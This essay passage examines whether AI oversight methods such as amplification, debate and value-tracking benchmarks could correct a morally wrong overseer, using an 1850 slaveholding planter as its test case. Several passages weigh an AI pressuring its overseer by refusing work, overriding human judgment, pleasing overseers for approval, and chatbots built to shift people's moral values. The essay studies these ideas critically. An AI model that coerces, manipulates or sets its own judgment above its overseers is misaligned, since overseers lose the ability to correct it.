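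Amplification has the same limit. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes it a better helper for the next round. Christiano and colleagues say that this process has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the answers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. If all goes well, the result approximates an enormous team of copies of that person, so if he is a slaveholder, the copies will share his views on slavery. The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, with a program in place of the person, so they did not test what happens to values.

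*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out his bias could produce unbiased debates, while one who enjoys hearing his bias confirmed could produce debates more biased than he is. Researchers cannot easily test this without ground truth. The essay proposes having judges hear debates about whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differ only in how Black or white their names sound. Nobody knows who deserves the interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. That agreement did not exist in 1850, so the same experiment would have lacked an accepted standard for measuring bias.

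Debate has had some success in correcting factual beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of an AI model raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. The gain is encouraging, but guessing would have produced 50 percent, and no participant's income depended on holding the mistaken belief. Weaker AI models acting as judges gained little in most settings, and some did worse.

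Prior beliefs still mattered in other studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and found that debate helped most among people with mainstream beliefs, who presumably needed the least correction. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and an AI judge, and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role.

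### An overseer in 1850

Suppose an educated planter near Charleston is training an AI system in 1850 to advise magistrates, and his verdicts are the standard for a good answer. A consistency check flags conflicts among all the answers he has approved. The repairs in the last column are conjecture, but they resemble ones that defenders of slavery made or proposed.

| Conflict the check would flag | Repair that helps the enslaved | Repair he could accept instead |
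|---|---|---|
| All men have a right to liberty, but he owns men | Free them | Liberty is only for people fit for it |
| Importing slaves from Africa is piracy, but selling them in Charleston is lawful | Ban the sales too | Reopen the African trade |
| Slaves are content, but he pays patrols to catch runaways | Admit that they are not content | Running away is a disease |
| Black people cannot learn, but the law forbids teaching them to read | Teach them | They can learn, but reading would make them restless |
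| Marriage is sacred, but he sells husbands away from their wives | Free both | Keep couples together as slaves |

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he gave the Greek name drapetomania. In 1856 James Adams, the governor of South Carolina, told the legislature, "If the trade be piracy, the slave must be plunder." He was right that the law was inconsistent in banning the African slave trade while allowing slavery, but he wanted to remove the inconsistency by reopening the trade and enslaving more people.

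The check would do some good. The planter would have to stop saying that Black people cannot learn, and a rule against separating couples would spare many families. But the procedure does not favor the middle column, and training could make matters worse. In a debate, one system would argue for slavery and be rewarded for finding the repair the planter likes best, and a capable system might defend slavery better than Thornwell did.

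Caution would not help much either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that an AI system facing serious moral disagreement can usually fall back on doing nothing while people deliberate further, but in the United States in 1850, doing nothing would have left more than three million people enslaved.

### What else could have moved him

The history suggests adding four things to the check: testimony, working alternatives, claims by the people affected, and costs. How an AI process could use each is again an inference, since nobody has tested this on an overseer of this kind.

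An AI system could supply real testimony from written records. In 1839 the abolitionist Theodore Weld published *American Slavery As It Is*, which he compiled with Angelina and Sarah Grimké partly from Southern newspapers. Slaveholders had placed advertisements in these papers describing runaways by their scars and brands, so a planter could hardly dismiss the evidence as abolitionist invention. The Grimké sisters spent months reading thousands of newspapers, and a current AI system could do much of that work in hours. But it could only simulate the testimony of a field hand who left no record. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test for models that speak for the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behavior. A planter could rightly dismiss a simulated slave's complaint as invented.

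Information about alternatives could have hardened the planter's position, because an honest AI system would have had to report the fall in West Indian sugar output. The system could also have designed a plan for compensation or a gradual change of crops, but the planter might not have believed the plan would work until a neighbor had succeeded with it.

Claims by the people affected are harder for AI to replace. An AI system could carry slaves' complaints to a magistrate if someone let them speak to it. Courts in the slave states generally refused to hear Black testimony against white people, so the obstacle was a lack of permission rather than of technology. A model playing a slave could argue eloquently for freedom, but it could not run away. Escapes were evidence because the people who escaped risked a great deal, whereas a simulated escape shows only how someone trained the model.

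An AI system could predict a boycott or a revolt, but a prediction gives the planter no reason to change unless he believes it. The system could also put real pressure on him by refusing to work for him. That would be a kind of contention, and as usual, bad causes could use it too. Letting AI systems pressure their overseers would be safe only if the systems had better values than the overseers, and nobody knows how to check that.

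### ProgressGym's nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues treat moral change as something an AI system could learn from the past. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, and used it to adapt a small and a large Llama 3 model from Meta to each of nine centuries, making 18 models in total. The models stand in for the people of their time. Each model answers a questionnaire of 5,104 items, which yields a profile of 19 numbers, such as how much weight the model gives to loyalty.

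The project then sets three tasks for a separate AI system:

- Follow: keep up with the values of each century's model as time passes.
- Predict: get close to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: influence the simulated people while learning from them, so that they end up close to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues tried retraining the system on each century's preferences. They also tried extending the trend and training the system on the preferences predicted for the next century. Suppose −1 means preferring one answer to a moral question and +1 means preferring the other. If people moved from −1 to +1 over one century, extending the trend in a straight line gives +3 for the next, a much stronger preference for the second answer.

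The best scores were 7.0 out of 8 for following, 31.7 out of 45 for predicting and 39.0 out of 45 for coevolving. The highest prediction score came from a method that kept up with current values without forecasting, although the forecasting approach beat it when both used another training technique. The tests used only the small models, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

One weakness is that the simulated people are not very historical. Llama 3 had read the modern internet before it saw any medieval text, and another modern model cleaned up the old documents used in training and put them into modern English. When someone asked the large thirteenth-century model about God and the king, part of its answer began, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God," which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a thirteenth-century friar. Qiu and colleagues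 acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends poorly, and that extending trends cannot produce a new moral concept.

A more basic problem is that the scores for predicting and coevolving count closeness to later values as progress. This is dangerous when opinion gets worse, as educated Southern opinion on slavery did. A planter who called slavery an evil in 1790 might have had a grandson who called it a positive good in 1850. On the scale above, a straight line would predict an even firmer defender of slavery in 1910. That forecast would have been wrong because of a war, which earlier answers to a questionnaire would not have shown. British text from the same period would have shown the opposite trend, so the result depends on whose writing the researchers include.

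*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, counts *ProgressGym* among a growing number of attempts to make AI systems adapt to changing values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks what such systems should do when a person's moral preferences change from one occasion to the next, and whether the earlier or later preference should count. The Southern case suggests that the later preference is not always better.

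### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have since trained models from scratch on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes the risk they want to avoid, which is that a modern model will bring present-day knowledge and norms into its imitation of the past. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does something similar for Polish text from before 1918.

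Keeping later knowledge out of a model with a historical cutoff is difficult. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identifies who was the American president in 1936. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports that an early version of a collection of old Chinese books effectively stopped at 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material. Some later text remained even after careful cleaning.

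Researchers have begun to use such models to influence people's moral views. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to predict how an AI model would judge morally contested situations. Half predicted Talkie's judgments and half predicted a current model's. People tend to think that past societies were more moral than their own, and this belief weakened more in the Talkie group. Yakura and colleagues caution that the model is not a person from 1930 and does not establish what people then believed. The two models also differ in size and skill, so Talkie's training cutoff may not explain the whole effect.

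These models make a better test of debate possible. Researchers could train a model on text from before 1770, have it judge a debate about slavery between two modern systems, and see whether the debate moves it toward abolition or helps it find better excuses for slavery. Nearly everyone now agrees about slavery, which gives researchers a standard for judging the result. The result would still be only suggestive. There is much less text from before 1770 than from the nineteenth century, and any later writing that leaked into the training data would bias the judge toward modern views. The model would also have no money at stake, so the test could show how arguments affect a set of recorded opinions but not how they affect someone who profits from slavery.

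### The case for expecting help from AI

Some philosophers expect AI systems to see moral truths that people miss. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that AI will discover them and come to share them with us. It concedes, however, that nobody knows how to discover such truths. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) similarly suggests that if some moral judgments are universally true, an AI system capable of open reflection could converge on them.

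A more down-to-earth case does not depend on moral realism. An AI system can search centuries of arguments and compare far more cases than a person can. It also has no money at stake. In much of this history, people such as slaveholders resisted good arguments because they would have lost money by accepting them, so a reasoner without that stake might do better.

The history supports the point about interests more than the point about search. The main arguments were usually old by the time reform came, so a better search would mostly have found arguments that people were already ignoring. It might have been more useful for finding facts and alternatives. An AI system is also not guaranteed to lack a stake, since its developer may profit from a practice, and a system that learns from its overseers' approval has something like a stake in pleasing them.

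AI systems may not reason consistently about morality either. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three fairly small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, and asked each several versions of the same moral problem. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78 percent of the comparisons. Larger models did better on a simpler test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five leading families gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten problems when the wording changed. But some verdicts changed with the demographic details of the people involved. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts changed in this way on three problems out of ten, or one in ten when it reasoned before answering.

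Changing a verdict because of who is involved is the sort of inconsistency that critics of slavery complained about, so it is worth fixing. Nokhiz and colleagues call internal coherence a necessary step toward aligning AI with human values. Even if they are right, coherence would not be enough, because a coherent model could still defend slavery.

### How an error could become permanent

The pessimists' main worry is feedback. People tell an AI system what they think, the system learns from them, and they then take its answers as independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this with a mathematical model in which people try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person has evidence of her own and also listens to the AI, which in turn learns from everyone. Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person,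 and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. If

(*N* − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain not to settle on the truth. Below that threshold, people's own evidence eventually wins.

With 100 people and trust of 0.05 in both directions, the left side is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. If trust rises to 0.2 in both directions, the left side is 4, and everyone grows more confident in the same false answer because people hear their own opinions repeated back and mistake them for new evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

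Their evidence from real use is mixed. In a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the theory predicts. In some cases, though, variety increased over time.

The model may be too optimistic about moral questions. It assumes that each person's evidence is right on average, so errors cancel out when people are independent. Southern planters had the same interests and heard from the same neighbors, so their errors did not cancel out. A group like that could settle on a false belief even below the threshold, with no AI involved.

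AI could also change values without spreading any false belief. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a formal model of people who let an AI commit them to cooperating. The commitment gives selfish people a material advantage, and the share of people willing to cooperate when others do falls over time. Letting people refuse to deal with one another can prevent this. Persuasion is a more direct route. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers instructed to push harsh and lenient judgments in opposite directions, and whoever runs such a system chooses which way it pushes.

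### What developers let their models do about it

AI companies have published documents on how a model should act when it disagrees with its developer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says the company does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by Anthropic's own mistakes or those of its time. Claude may object, and may refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, but it must not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. If Claude comes to understand ethics better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will persuade them by legitimate argument. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allows less moral initiative and says that a model should not make itself an enforcer of laws or morality.

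Under Anthropic's constitution, a model working for the planter in 1850 could have told him that slavery was wrong and refused to write an advertisement for a runaway, but the planter could then have retrained it. The model should also have taken a serious conflict between its conclusions and values most people share as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. Whether abolition conflicted with such values in South Carolina would have depended on whether "most people" included the slaves, who outnumbered white people there. Anthropic sets these limits because nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good enough to trust its judgment over human oversight. That reason is sensible, but the limits would still have left the planter in control of the model.
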